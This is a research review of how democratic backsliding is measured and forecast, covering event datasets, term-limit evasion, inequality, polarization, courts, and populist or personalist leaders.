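Baron and colleagues used DEED to examine two countries where V-Dem's expert scores and Little and Meng's index of countable facts disagree. In Turkey, the two measures moved together until about 2012. V-Dem's score then fell by an amount that only five other countries matched over the same period, while Little and Meng's index barely changed.

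DEED records few events in Turkey before 2013 and many in 2013 and 2016. In 2013 the government violently put down protests against its urban development plans, and in 2016 it responded to a failed coup with a state of emergency and widespread arrests. Baron and colleagues conclude that the countable facts probably understate Turkey's decline. The index barely responded because seven of its 12 components did not change from 2000 to 2020, according to the supplement to *An Events-Based Approach to Understanding Democratic Erosion*, an article by four of the same researchers. The unchanged components include the existence of term limits and of rules for dismissing the leader.

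The measures for Brazil diverged in 2016. By 2020, V-Dem's score was at its lowest since 2000, while Little and Meng's index was at its highest. The number of events in DEED peaked in 2018, around Bolsonaro's election campaign, and Baron and colleagues found that he mostly did not act on his threats. They conclude that V-Dem's experts probably overstated the decline.

The conclusion about Turkey is more convincing than the one about Brazil. V-Dem's score for Brazil began to fall two years before the 2018 peak, so alarm at Bolsonaro's campaign cannot explain the whole drop. The comparison also stops in 2020, two years before the coup conspiracy that the Cline Center records in Brazil. Two of the components that moved in Little and Meng's index were whether the incumbent party had lost the last election and how long the ruling party had held office. An outsider's victory can improve both, so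 the election that worried the experts may have helped to raise the index.

DEED also doesn't provide an independent check in either case. Its categories include media repression and curtailed civil liberties, which V-Dem's experts also rate, and DEED's coders presumably learn of the same incidents from much the same news as those experts.

### Selection on the outcome

The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Learn About The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset Methodology* states that a country is eligible only if its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index has fallen far enough at some point since 2000. For a forecaster, this is selection on the outcome, because countries qualify by having already undergone the decline the forecaster is trying to predict.

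Suppose leaders threaten the courts in 40 of 100 democracies. Sixteen of those 40 then decline, as do 4 of the other 60. The risk of decline is therefore 40 percent after a threat and about 7 percent without one. A dataset limited to the 20 decliners would make threats look like an excellent warning, because 16 of the 20 had threats beforehand and the 24 threatened countries that did not decline would be missing. A model trained on it could still learn something about timing from the quiet years before each decline, but not which countries are at risk.

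Version 7 has largely removed this problem. According to the Democratic Erosion Consortium's codebook, earlier versions covered only backsliding countries, and Version 7 dropped that restriction. The methodology page still gives the old rule. Coders also read every Freedom House annual report from 2000 to 2023 for every country in the dataset, so they reviewed stable countries in the same way as declining ones. This review added 17,436 events, about three-quarters of the total.

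The older quarter of the data comes from student case studies, which the *Events-Based Approach* supplement describes as covering countries that are "plausibly experiencing democratic erosion", so those countries will tend to have extra events. Each event's identifier shows whether it came from a student or from Freedom House, so a forecaster can drop the student events and see whether the results hold. Coders had not finished 20 countries when version 7 came out, and a model should treat those countries as missing data, not as having had no events.

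The Freedom House data also give the publication year of the report behind each event, so a researcher can reconstruct what a reader of those reports would have known at the time of a past forecast, but a student may have written a case study years after the events in it. Neither source helps with a live forecast yet, because the data stop in 2023.

### Which attacks succeed

In *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding*, Friesen and Riedl started from DEED and other sources to build a smaller, more detailed dataset called Democratic Attack and Resistance Events (DARE). It covers 1,170 attacks on democracy in 14 countries, including Hungary, India, Poland, Tunisia and Venezuela. For each attack, coders recorded who started it, what it targeted, who resisted and whether it went through. They also scored its scope (how much of the target it affected) and its magnitude. The murder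 of a journalist, for instance, has the lowest scope and the highest magnitude.

The media were the most frequent target, with 23 percent of attacks, followed by civil society with 17 percent and civil liberties with 15 percent. Only 9 percent targeted the judiciary and 4 percent the legislature, but attacks on institutions were more severe, and the most severe attacks were the most likely to take a legal form. An early-warning system that counts incidents will therefore mostly track pressure on journalists and activists, and could miss a law that gives the executive control of a court.

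A raw count of attacks is a poor measure of how far a country's democracy has declined. Tunisia's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 0.34 with 40 recorded attacks, while Serbia's fell by 0.26 with 165.

Seventy-one percent of attacks went through in full, 18 percent went through in part, and 11 percent failed. Resistance by judges had the strongest association with failure, followed by resistance from the bureaucracy and the legislature. Street protest had a much weaker association. The measure inflates the association for judges, because a ruling that strikes down a law counts as both judicial resistance and a failed attack.

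The most useful result for forecasters is that judges resisted attacks less often when the ruling party held more seats in the legislature, a number known in advance. Judges offered some resistance to 27 percent of attacks when the ruling party lacked a majority, 14 percent when it had one, and 5 percent when it held two-thirds of the seats. Resistance was also less effective when the ruling party was stronger. Friesen and Riedl estimate that going from no judicial resistance to the maximum raised the chance of blocking an attack by 66 percentage points under a minority government and 35 points under a supermajority.

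DARE can help estimate whether an attack on democracy will succeed once it has begun, but not how likely a power grab is to begin. Friesen and Riedl deliberately chose governments that were already attacking democracy, so the dataset has no governments that were not. It also omits attacks that leaders never tried because they looked hopeless, and 30 percent of its events come from Turkey and Serbia.

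### Term limits and their expiry dates

Term-limit evasion is easier to date than court-packing or media capture because the constitution sets years in advance when a president must leave office. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) used these dates to avoid selecting on the outcome in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*. They listed every presidential term due to expire under a term limit between 2000 and August 2018, which gave 234 cases in 106 countries, and then recorded what each president did.

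They counted 60 attempts to get around the term limit, or about one for every four terms that expired. They estimated that about one-third of presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term tried, or about one-half when the strongest democracies are excluded. None of the presidents who tried simply ignored the constitution.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
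| Get a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The 100 percent success rates in the table come from very few cases. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The overall rate of two-thirds is probably too high because, as with self-coups, abandoned plans often go unrecorded. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay in office but knew it would never work, but Versteeg and colleagues did not count this as an attempt.

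Even so, these base rates are high for this field. If half of the presidents who reach the end of their last term outside the strongest democracies try to stay, and two-thirds of those succeed, about one in three overstays. A forecaster can start from that figure as the term limit approaches and then adjust it for the country.

Versteeg and colleagues date each evasion attempt to the year the president's term was due to end, but the decisive step often comes earlier. Cameroon's parliament abolished presidential term limits in 2008, three years before Paul Biya's term was due to end. A forecast of evasion should therefore resolve on the first formal step, such as a bill or a court petition.

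The indicator is also of little use in parliamentary systems, which generally set no term limit for a prime minister. It could give no warning about Viktor Orbán in Hungary or Narendra Modi in India.

### What stops an evasion

Versteeg and colleagues disagree with Friesen and Riedl about courts. In the term-limit data, only Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped an attempt, when it blocked Álvaro Uribe's bid for a third term. Niger's court tried to stop one but failed. In 30 percent of the successful evasions, a court helped the president. Popular resistance stopped most of the failed attempts, as in Burkina Faso, where protesters burned the legislature.

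The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Friesen and Riedl measure what happens when judges resist, and in their data judges seldom resist a ruling party with a supermajority. Amending the constitution, the most common method, usually takes a supermajority, so the presidents best placed to do it are also the ones whose courts are least likely to object.

Protest may matter more for term limits than for other attacks because an amendment is public and gives opponents something to organize against. But the coding rules also make this finding more likely. When a president made no formal proposal, Versteeg and colleagues treated social unrest as one of two signs that the attempt was serious. An informal plan that failed without protest was therefore less likely to be included than one that failed amid protests, though they say such judgment calls affected only a few cases.

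Two recent failed attempts to stay in power fit neither account neatly. *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a Freedom House report (Grothe and Vaughan 2026), describes how Senegal's Constitutional Council stopped President Macky Sall from delaying the February 2024 election, amid strong opposition from civil society. In Indonesia, power brokers inside the ruling coalition kept President Joko Widodo from seeking a third term.

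### Recent evasions

Grothe and Vaughan find that the current head of state in at least 36 countries has changed the rules on term limits or benefited from such a change. El Salvador joined them in July 2025, when a legislature full of President Nayib Bukele's loyalists extended the presidential term from five years to six and abolished term limits. Chad's government also abolished term limits in October 2025 and extended the term from five years to seven. That same month, Djibouti's lawmakers removed an age limit so that Ismail Omar Guelleh could run for a sixth term.

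A new constitution in 2024 replaced Togo's presidential system with a parliamentary one, and President Faure Gnassingbé moved to a powerful new post that has no term limit and no direct election. A dataset that records only changes to presidential term limits could miss this case. *Autocoups Redefined* (Zhu 2024) treats the transfer of supreme authority to a new office as a separate method of extending power, and counts any extension that benefits the sitting leader, however legal it looks. That rule is easy to apply, but the paper also counts any election the incumbent wins with more than 90 percent of the vote, which makes it harder to separate term-limit evasion from vote rigging.

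Grothe and Vaughan say that presidents are evading term limits more and more often. Cassani (2020), after a preliminary look at data on sub-Saharan Africa, instead emphasizes that leaders there increasingly respect them. Both can be right, since evasions can become more numerous while more leaders also reach a limit and leave. Grothe and Vaughan list evasions but do not count the presidents who stepped down on time, so their total cannot show whether the rate of evasion has risen.

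### Does evasion come before the decline?

More than 85 percent of the presidents seeking to prolong their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, and the rest govern Partly Free ones. This suggests evasion mostly happens where democracy is already weak, but the ratings are recent and many of the evasions are old, so the evasions may have helped lower some countries' ratings.

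Cassani and Tomini (2024), in *Time to go*, compared African countries where term limits held and found that the existing level of democracy was decisive when a limit came under threat. This suggests that weak democracy leads to term-limit evasion. *Africa's Lame Ducks*, a statistical study of 1990 to 2020, provides evidence for an effect in the other direction, linking term limits to better rule of law under the presidents they bind. But presidents who accept a limit may be more law-abiding to begin with.

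A stronger test would compare countries whose leaders evaded term limits with countries that had been on the same path until the evasion. *Undermining Democracy*, by Sert, Batista and colleagues, does this for 428 presidential terms in 67 African and Latin American countries from 1988 to 2023. It uses synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the comparison countries so that their earlier trend matches that of the countries where evasion occurred. Even this method cannot fully isolate the effect of the evasion, because a leader who removes a term limit has probably planned other ways to tilt the next election.

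Term-limit evasion can predict democratic decline without causing it, but only if it comes first, and in several recent cases it came late. In V-Dem's 2026 data, Togo's decline begins in 2017, seven years before the new constitution. In Guinea-Bissau, President Umaro Sissoco Embaló postponed the election due in November 2024, the same year that V-Dem's March 2025 list gives for the start of the country's decline. El Salvador's legislature abolished term limits three years after it approved a 2022 state of emergency that let Bukele suspend freedom of assembly and due process.

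Term-limit evasion is therefore a poor early warning that a healthy democracy is about to decline. It is more useful for forecasting whether a particular leader will still be in office in five years, and whether a country already in decline will decline further. The approaching end of a president's last permitted term predicts the start of a decline better than evasion does, especially when the president's party has enough seats to change the constitution.

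Evading term limits may also raise the risk of an ordinary coup. In Guinea, soldiers ousted Alpha Condé in 2021, the year after he used a new constitution to win a third term. In Honduras, the army arrested and exiled Manuel Zelaya in 2009 after he tried to hold a referendum on abolishing term limits. Zhu cites a finding that 62 percent of leaders who extended their terms in non-democratic countries after 1945 were later ousted or assassinated in office. That figure has no comparison group, and dictators often lose power violently whether or not they have extended a term. To use it in a coup forecast, a researcher would need the same percentage for similar leaders who never faced a limit.

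## Country conditions that precede autocratization in democracies

An approaching term limit is a warning sign only in countries that have term limits, and only near the end of a leader's last permitted term. Researchers have therefore also looked for conditions that change more slowly, such as poverty, inequality and weak courts, and that make some democracies more likely to decline. These conditions could help a forecaster decide which countries to watch, even if they are little help in predicting when a decline will start.

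### Avoiding a decline and surviving one

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) divides democratic resilience into two stages. In the first, a democracy avoids autocratization altogether. If an episode begins, the democracy can show resilience in the second stage by stopping the decline before it breaks down.

Between 1900 and 2019, 96 autocratization episodes began over 4,374 country-years in which a democracy could have entered one, a base rate of 2.2 percent a year. Since 1993 the rate has been closer to 3 percent, which would mean about two new episodes a year among the 74 democracies at risk in V-Dem's data for 2025. Of the completed episodes, 77 percent ended in democratic breakdown. That share was nearly the same before and after 1993, so episodes have become more common but not more likely to end in breakdown.

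Boese and colleagues then tested which conditions in one year went with resilience in the next:

| Condition | Avoiding onset | Avoiding breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judicial constraints on the executive | More likely | More likely |
| Strong legislative constraints on the executive | No clear link | No clear link |
| Long past experience of democracy | More likely | More likely |
| Higher income per person | More likely | No clear link |
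| More democratic neighbors | No clear link | More likely |

A forecaster therefore needs one model for whether a decline will start and another for how it will end. The first-stage results use 3,864 country-years and the second-stage results only 352, so finding no association in the right-hand column is weaker evidence that none exists than finding none in the left-hand column. Both stages include declines that began with coups and invasions, and these declines may have different causes from those led by an elected president.

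### Income, growth and middling levels of democracy

Djuve and colleagues can separate some of these causes because their data record how each regime ended. Across 16,435 country-years from 1789 to 2014, covering both autocracies and democracies, regimes were more likely to break down in poor countries, after slow growth and at middling levels of democracy. The income result was the least secure, because it lost statistical significance when they compared each country only with itself over time.

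The three conditions matter for different kinds of breakdown. Doubling a country's income is associated with an estimated 37 percent lower odds of a breakdown through a popular uprising. The corresponding reductions are about 14 percent for coups and 1 percent for changes guided by the incumbent, and neither differs clearly from zero. Slow growth precedes coups and uprisings but not guided changes, so a recession is a better warning of a coup or uprising than of a change guided by the incumbent.

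The level of democracy was the only clear predictor of guided change. The estimated risk is highest at a middling EDI of about 0.37, well below the 0.5 that a country needs to count as a democracy, so among democracies the risk falls as the score rises. The odds of a guided change are about ten times as high at 0.6 as at 0.8.

This is only indirect evidence about power grabs, because the guided category includes leaders who liberalized their countries and leaves out self-coups, which Djuve and colleagues code separately. A weak democracy may be more likely to change in either direction.

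### Are rich and old democracies safe?

*Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) studies something closer to executive aggrandizement and finds that wealth and age protect a democracy less. It covers 92 countries from 1995 to 2020. Rau and Stokes count a democracy as eroding when V-Dem's indicators show declines both in checks by courts or legislatures and in checks by voters, the media or civil society, and when the incumbent's power grab caused these declines. They found 23 spells of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

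Income had almost no relationship with erosion when Rau and Stokes controlled for inequality. When they also controlled for the year, halving a country's income was associated with about 44 percent higher odds of erosion, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The second estimate deserves more weight because their income figures include inflation, so they rise over time in most countries, and erosion also became more common over the period. Without the control for year, these two trends can hide a protective effect of wealth.

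*Economic Development and Democracy*, a review of the debate over modernization theory, finds that higher income strongly predicts democratic survival over 10 to 20 years, but not necessarily over shorter periods. It suggests that development has its effect during disruptions such as an economic crisis, a military defeat or a change of leader. If that is right, income belongs in a forecast of where democracy will survive until 2040, but it will add little to a forecast for next year.

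Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, accepts that development protects democracy, partly because a large private sector and middle class make it harder for a leader to monopolize power. But he thinks development prevents collapse better than it prevents backsliding. Of the 24 backsliding democracies he discusses, 12 became electoral autocracies, but the United States and South Korea, two of the richest, did not.

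Boese and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with higher income helping democracies avoid the onset of autocratization but not survive it once it began. The two claims are partly compatible, because a country that avoids onset also avoids the breakdown that might have followed. They conflict on whether a rich democracy already in decline is more likely to survive than a poor one, and too few rich democracies have been in that position to settle the question.

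The effect of a democracy's age is even more disputed. Rau and Stokes found no sign that older democracies were less likely to erode, even without the United States in the sample, but Boese and colleagues found that past democratic experience predicted resilience at both stages. The most likely explanation is that Boese and colleagues include coups, which mostly threaten young democracies, while Rau and Stokes exclude democracies that fell to coups. Forecasters concerned with erosion by elected leaders should not treat a long democratic history as strong protection.

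### Inequality

Inequality was the strongest economic predictor of democratic erosion in Rau and Stokes's study. They measured it after taxes and benefits with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it. A country 10 points more unequal than another had almost twice the odds of being in a spell of erosion. The estimated risk in any one year was 4 percent at Sweden's level of inequality (26.4), 8.4 percent at that of the United States (38.4) and 31 percent at that of South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data.

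The result held when inequality was measured by the share of income or wealth going to the top 1 percent, the top 10 percent or the bottom half. It also held in comparisons of each country only with itself over time, so fixed national characteristics cannot explain all of it. Reverse causation seems unlikely, since income became more equal under some of the leaders who eroded democracy, including Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador.

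Rau and Stokes suggest that inequality makes many voters feel that elite institutions have failed them, so a leader can attack courts or the press without losing much support. Inequality also increases partisan polarization, but it still predicted democratic erosion when they controlled for polarization.

The main weakness for forecasting is that these percentages give the chance that a country is eroding in a given year, not the chance that erosion will start. A nine-year spell of erosion therefore counts nine times, and the data include only 23 starts. The sample also depends on later events. It consists of countries that either eroded or stayed democratic until 2020, so a forecaster in 1995 could not have known which countries belonged in it.

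### Courts and legislatures

Boese and colleagues say their findings support the idea that judges are the "last bulwark" of democracy. The link between court strength and democratic resilience was modest at onset, and most democracies with even moderately strong courts avoided a decline. The link was much larger once a decline was under way.

The onset result may partly reflect late dating, because the EDI does not cover judicial checks and a leader can weaken the courts before an episode's recorded start. Boese and colleagues measured judicial constraints one year before the outcome, but the attack on the courts could have begun even earlier. Rau and Stokes's study cannot settle the question, because it uses weakened courts to help identify erosion.

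Legislative oversight shows no clear link to autocratization, which is surprising given how often parliaments are the target. The V-Dem measure captures whether a legislature oversees the executive in practice, not how many seats the president's party holds. Friesen and Riedl found that judges resisted less when the ruling party had more seats, so seat shares may be worth testing even if the oversight measure doesn't improve forecasts.

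### Polarization and a test with matched countries

Van Lit looks for pairs of countries that were similar in most respects but of which only one later autocratized. Ordinary regressions, by contrast, compare very different countries and rely on statistical controls to make the comparison fair. He ran 21 of these paired comparisons on the same 50 incumbent-led episodes, each time allowing one condition to differ.

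Hungary's episode, which V-Dem's data date from 2006, illustrates the method. To test whether it matters that a legislature investigates the executive, van Lit needed a country whose opposition parties, parliamentary questioning and oversight agencies were about as strong as Hungary's. The search has seven steps:

1. Keep only countries in the same region, in this case Eastern Europe.
2. Remove Hungary itself, in every year.
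3. Remove candidates that differ too much from Hungary in 2005, the year before onset. The limit is 0.1 on scales that run from 0 to 1.
4. Add the previous year for each remaining candidate, so that the comparison covers two years.
5. Remove candidates that were not democracies in both years.
6. Calculate how far each candidate is from Hungary across all the matching measures and both years.
7. Choose the closest, which was Albania in 2013 and 2014.

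If investigations by the legislature protect democracy, they should tend to be stronger in the matched countries than in the countries that autocratized. The final analysis tests this across all the pairs using six regressions, some of which also control for income, population and the previous level of democracy.

Only ideological polarization was significant in all six versions, with less polarized countries less likely to autocratize. V-Dem's experts score polarization by how far disagreements over major political issues lead to serious clashes. No measure of courts, legislatures, accountability or public support for democracy had a clear effect. Women's participation in civil society organizations was significant in two of the six versions.

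The size of the polarization effect is very uncertain. In the simplest version, a country 0.1 less polarized on the 0-to-1 scale had about 82 percent lower odds of onset, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 96 percent.

There is also a serious risk that the polarization result is due to chance. Even with no real effects, 21 independent tests would have about a two-in-three chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5 percent level. The p-values for polarization were around 0.02 to 0.03, well above the 0.002 that a strict correction for 21 tests would require. Agreement across six versions doesn't remove this problem, because all six use the same pairs.

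The pairs also match only on conditions related to the one being studied. For ideological polarization, these were public support for democracy and hostility between political camps, so a polarized country and its match could still have had very different courts or levels of inequality. The onset dates also sometimes precede the leader of interest. Hungary was matched using conditions in 2004 and 2005, five years before Viktor Orbán won his two-thirds majority.

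Even so, polarization has support beyond van Lit's study. Rau and Stokes, using a different sample and outcome, found that it predicted erosion whether they measured hostility between parties or disagreement over issues. But both studies rely on V-Dem's experts, who may rate a country as more polarized once its leader has begun attacking opponents.

The findings on courts are much less conclusive. Each comparison had only 28 to 48 matched episodes, and van Lit warns that a lack of evidence doesn't show that institutions don't matter. His question is also narrower than a forecaster's, since he asks whether strong courts protect a democracy when its legislature and civil society are no stronger than elsewhere. If strong courts usually come with strong legislatures, they can still help identify safer countries, whichever institution protects them.

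All these studies share a problem that van Lit describes. A democracy with no recorded decline may have resisted a would-be autocrat, or may never have had one. Data on the leader in office, such as whether he or she is a populist, could help distinguish the two cases.

### Why a significant predictor may not improve a forecast

A statistically significant coefficient means that a relationship this strong would be unlikely to appear by chance. The relationship can still be too weak to separate countries where autocratization will begin from those where it won't. Suppose half of 4,000 country-years have some risk factor, and that onset follows in 4 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. The factor doubles the risk, and the difference is highly significant (p ≈ 0.0002). But a forecaster who flagged every country-year with the factor would be wrong 96 times out of 100 and would still miss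 a third of the onsets. The AUC-ROC would be 0.59, compared with 0.5 for random ranking.

A predictor can also duplicate information in other predictors. If poor countries tend to have weak courts, income may be significant by itself but add nothing once the model includes court strength. Some relationships also weaken over time. The age of a democracy was a good predictor when coups were the main danger, so a model fitted to the 1960s would give it too much weight today.

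Rau and Stokes report an AUC-ROC of 0.80 for a model that uses inequality, income and the year. This score measures how well the model ranks countries by their risk of erosion, not how often its predictions are correct, though they describe it as predicting erosion correctly 80 percent of the time.

In another comparison, adding inequality to polarization and the year raised the AUC-ROC from 0.83 to 0.88. This is better evidence of usefulness than a p-value, but the scores were not calculated on later years held back for testing. The year also accounts for some of the ranking, since erosion was more common in 2019 than in 1997. It can't help rank countries for next year because it is the same for all of them.

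### Predictors that a forecast needs

In *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova (2026) trained a neural network on 23 variables for 113 countries from 1900 to 2001. The network used the previous eight years to forecast the next value of each variable that changes over time. Unlike a standard linear model, it allows an effect to vary in size or direction. They then removed one relationship at a time and checked whether the forecasts became significantly worse. A second, stricter threshold kept only the relationships that made the most difference to the forecasts.

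The table compares Coppedge and colleagues' results for the EDI with those of an earlier linear model that Coppedge and other co-authors published in 2022. Coppedge and colleagues repeated their analysis five times because training a neural network involves some randomness.

| Predictor of the EDI | Significant in the 2022 model? | Runs in which the forecast needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Participation in civil society | Yes | 5 of 5 |
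| Rule of law | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Institutionalized parties | No | 5 of 5 |
| Literacy | No | 4 of 5 |
| Income per person | No | 4 of 5 |
| Share of income from agriculture | Yes | 0 of 5 |

Statistical significance was a poor guide to how useful four of these six predictors were for forecasting. Agriculture's share of income was significant in the earlier model, which used only ten variables, but the larger model could forecast the EDI without it because its influence ran through other variables, such as literacy. Significance understated the importance of income per person. Higher income was associated with a lower democracy score in poor countries and a higher one in rich countries, and a linear model averaged the two effects to nearly zero.

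The network's squared forecast errors were about 10 percent smaller than those of the best linear model. This gain is modest, and the evaluation data overlap in time with the training data, so the test is easier than a live forecast. Coppedge and colleagues also removed each relationship without refitting the network. Some pairs of variables have correlations of up to 0.9, and a refitted network might have replaced a missing predictor with a similar one, so the removal test may overstate how many predictors a forecaster needs. Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not establish causes in the usual sense, because an unmeasured factor could drive both a predictor and the democracy score.

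This study's outcome, the EDI, also differs from autocratization onset. The EDI changes little in most years, and a variable that helps forecast its slow rise over a century may not help forecast the start of a fall. Civil society, for example, was the strongest predictor of the EDI in this study but had no clear effect on the onset of incumbent-led episodes in van Lit's. This study's data also stop in 2001, before most of the recent takeovers by elected leaders.

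A direct test would be to fit two models to data up to about 2010, one with polarization and inequality and one without, and compare how well they ranked countries by risk of onset in later years. With about two onsets a year, ten test years would contain only around twenty events, and fewer if the test covered only declines led by the incumbent, so the test could easily miss a real but modest improvement.

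## Populist and personalist leaders as a warning sign

Inequality and weak courts change slowly, but a single election can bring in a leader who wants to escape every check on the office. Information about the leader could therefore help forecasters with timing, which is hard to predict from country conditions. Researchers have concentrated on two traits, populist rhetoric and personalist parties. Populist rhetoric divides society into a true people and a hostile elite, and presents the politician as the people's voice. A personalist party exists mainly to advance its leader's career. Viktor Orbán and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan are often cited as examples of both. Rhetoric might reveal what a leader wants to do, while the party affects whether anyone close to the leader will object.

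### Populists in power

Jordan Kyle and Yascha Mounk's *The Populist Harm to Democracy* (Tony Blair Institute, 2018) identified 46 populist leaders or parties that held executive office in 33 democracies between 1990 and 2018. About 24 percent of populists who took office in a democracy began democratic backsliding, compared with 6 percent of other elected leaders. The report counted any fall of at least one point on the Polity index, which runs from -10 to 10, as backsliding. This measure misses at least one well-known case, Hungary, where Polity still showed no decline in 2017.

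The fourfold gap exaggerates the difference in yearly risk. Populists stayed in office for six and a half years on average and other leaders for three, so populists had twice as long to do damage. Dividing each group's overall risk by its average time in office gives about 3.7 percent a year for populists and 2 percent for the rest. A yearly forecast needs this kind of correction, but this one is rough and may go too far, because some leaders stay in office longer by weakening elections.

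Kyle and Mounk also ran regressions that control for country conditions. When they compared each country only with itself over time, its Polity score was about 0.8 points lower under populists, a result just short of conventional statistical significance. In a separate model of outright breakdown, populist rule raised the yearly risk by only 13 percent. Populism therefore seems to add some predictive information beyond income and growth, but much less than the raw comparison suggests.

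Most populists governed without a recorded decline. On Freedom House's measures, 15 of the 45 populist governments elected between 1990 and 2014 significantly reduced civil liberties and political rights: five of 13 on the right, five of 15 on the left, and five of 17 that fit neither label. *Democracy and Populism* (Ruth-Lovell, Lührmann and Grahn 2019) matched populist governments in Europe and Latin America with V-Dem's data and also found significant backsliding in about a third, with democratic improvement in none. Since some countries later recovered, more than two-thirds of the governments must have done no lasting damage. Kurt Weyland, a political scientist who defines populism by personal leadership instead of ideas, counted only seven populists whose rule ended in democratic breakdown, all in conditions unusually favorable to the leader.

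The number of populists in office is also a poor guide to the global trend in democracy. The Tony Blair Institute's *Divisiveness or Delivery* puts it near a 20-year low at a time when V-Dem counted fewer liberal democracies than at any point in three decades.

### Ratings made with hindsight

Kyle and Mounk drew their list of populist leaders from articles about populism in 66 academic journals. Software searched the articles for leaders' names, researchers read the articles, and specialists checked the result. But scholars write more about a leader who attacks the courts than about one who governs quietly, so the list may leave out harmless populists.

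Erica Frantz, a political scientist who studies personalist rule, similarly argues in Democracy Paradox's *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies' Latest Threat* (2026) that experts became more likely to call Erdoğan a populist as he did more to harm democracy. A label that partly reflects the outcome leaks future information into a model, as backdated onsets do.

Using several lists only partly solves this. Cole and Schofer (2023) used three independently compiled lists to study populist rule between 1990 and 2017, and found that populists often carry out the changes their rhetoric implies. Using three lists protects against one team's odd choices, but all three teams could have compiled theirs with the same hindsight. Kyle and Mounk's count is also based on one of these lists.

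Speeches are better in principle because a researcher can select only those a politician gave before taking office. Medzihorsky and Lindberg (2024) explain in *Walking the Talk* that this is hard to do worldwide because recorded speeches are scarcer for poorer countries and earlier decades. They instead use V-Party, a V-Dem survey in which 665 experts rated more than 1,900 parties in 169 countries.

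Medzihorsky and Lindberg also think populism is the wrong trait to look for, since a party can attack elites and still respect democratic rules. They propose looking for anti-pluralism instead, which has four components: weak commitment to the democratic process, demonizing opponents, encouraging political violence, and disregard for minority rights. Their index runs from 0 to 1 and gives commitment to the democratic process twice the weight of violence or minority rights, and four times the weight of demonizing opponents.

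When an anti-pluralist party won an election or stayed in government after one, 29 percent of democracies declined the following year, compared with 4 percent when the governing party was pluralist. This gap is much bigger than the one Kyle and Mounk found, and it covers a single year. But some of these parties were already in power. Expert ratings of Fidesz's conduct before Hungary's 2014 election, for example, reflect four years of government, including its takeover of the constitutional court. A fair test of early warning would include only parties entering government for the first time.

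Even for new governments, the survey's wording doesn't fully prevent hindsight from affecting the ratings. The main question asks how committed a party's leaders were to democracy "prior to this election", but experts may answer it years after the election. V-Dem released the first ratings in 2020, so an expert judging Fidesz as it was in 2010 knew how the party had gone on to govern. Weidmann found that recent events shift V-Dem's ratings only slightly, though ratings of notorious parties may be more vulnerable.

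Hindsight cannot explain at least one of the index's successes. It scored the US Republican Party at 0.69 in 2018, compared with 0.35 for the British Conservatives and 0.05 for Germany's Christian Democrats, and Donald Trump tried to overturn an election two years later. He had already been president for almost two years by 2018, so the score was a warning about a sitting leader rather than a candidate.

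Judging candidates is harder. Kaufman points out that illiberal politicians campaign within the constitutional system and that their first attacks on it are usually small, so their intentions are unclear until they are close to power. Experts rating parties before an election would probably make more mistakes than the retrospective data imply.

### Parties built around a leader

Party personalism is easier to code in advance. *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), a summary by the think tank CNAS of a book by Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright, describes their data on the parties of democratically elected leaders from 1991 to 2020. *Personalism in Democracies* (2021), by the same researchers, explains an earlier version of their personalism measure and reports how it relates to democratic decline.

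The 2021 index combines ten items. Eight are facts about the leader's career before taking office, such as whether the leader created the party, how long he or she had belonged to it, and whether he or she had held local or national office with it. Experts rate the other two, which are how far the party serves one person's will and how far the government portrays the leader as having extraordinary qualities. A statistical model gives more weight to the items that best separate personalist leaders from others. It gives the most weight to the length of the leader's party experience and whether the leader created the party.

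Venezuela shows what each kind of item contributes. Hugo Chávez has an average score of 2.55 and his predecessor, Rafael Caldera, 1.30, while two earlier presidents from an established party score below -1. Both Chávez and Caldera had founded the parties that backed them, but Caldera did not run in the 1998 election and left office in 1999. Treating party creation as a warning sign in 1994 would therefore have produced a false alarm. The full index separates the two men better, partly because experts rated Chávez far higher on the cult of the leader. However, those ratings cover his years in office, so they reintroduce some hindsight.

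A forecaster can leave the expert ratings out of the index. Frantz and colleagues removed one item at a time, and each resulting version correlated above 0.95 with the full index, but they did not report a version without both expert items.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Among leaders who created their own party, 8.9 percent presided over a steep decline in democracy, meaning a fall of 10 percent or more from the level they inherited, compared with 2.9 percent of other leaders. Frantz and colleagues estimate that the yearly risk rises from just over 1 percent at low personalism to about 2.2 percent at high personalism, after controlling for country differences, the overall time trend, the initial level of democracy and the strength of the party system. The steep declines happened under only 27 leaders, so reclassifying a few cases could change these numbers.

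Founders were also more likely to be in office when democracy collapsed (12.5 percent versus 3.9 percent). This is weaker evidence about power grabs because some of these collapses were military coups against the leader, such as the one that Frantz and colleagues say removed Evo Morales in Bolivia in 2019. CNAS's *Democracy under Threat* (2023) attributes 64 percent of the democratic breakdowns of the 2010s to incumbents and the rest to coups.

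### Why party colleagues don't stop the leader

Suppose a president wants a law that would fill the constitutional court with loyalists. The president needs votes in parliament and ministers willing to carry out the law, so senior members of the governing party can block it. Established parties choose new leaders at regular intervals, as Frantz and her co-authors note in *Why Trump's control of the Republican Party is bad for democracy* (The Conversation). Ambitious members of such a party have a reason to block the law, because they lose their chance to lead if the president becomes impossible to replace.

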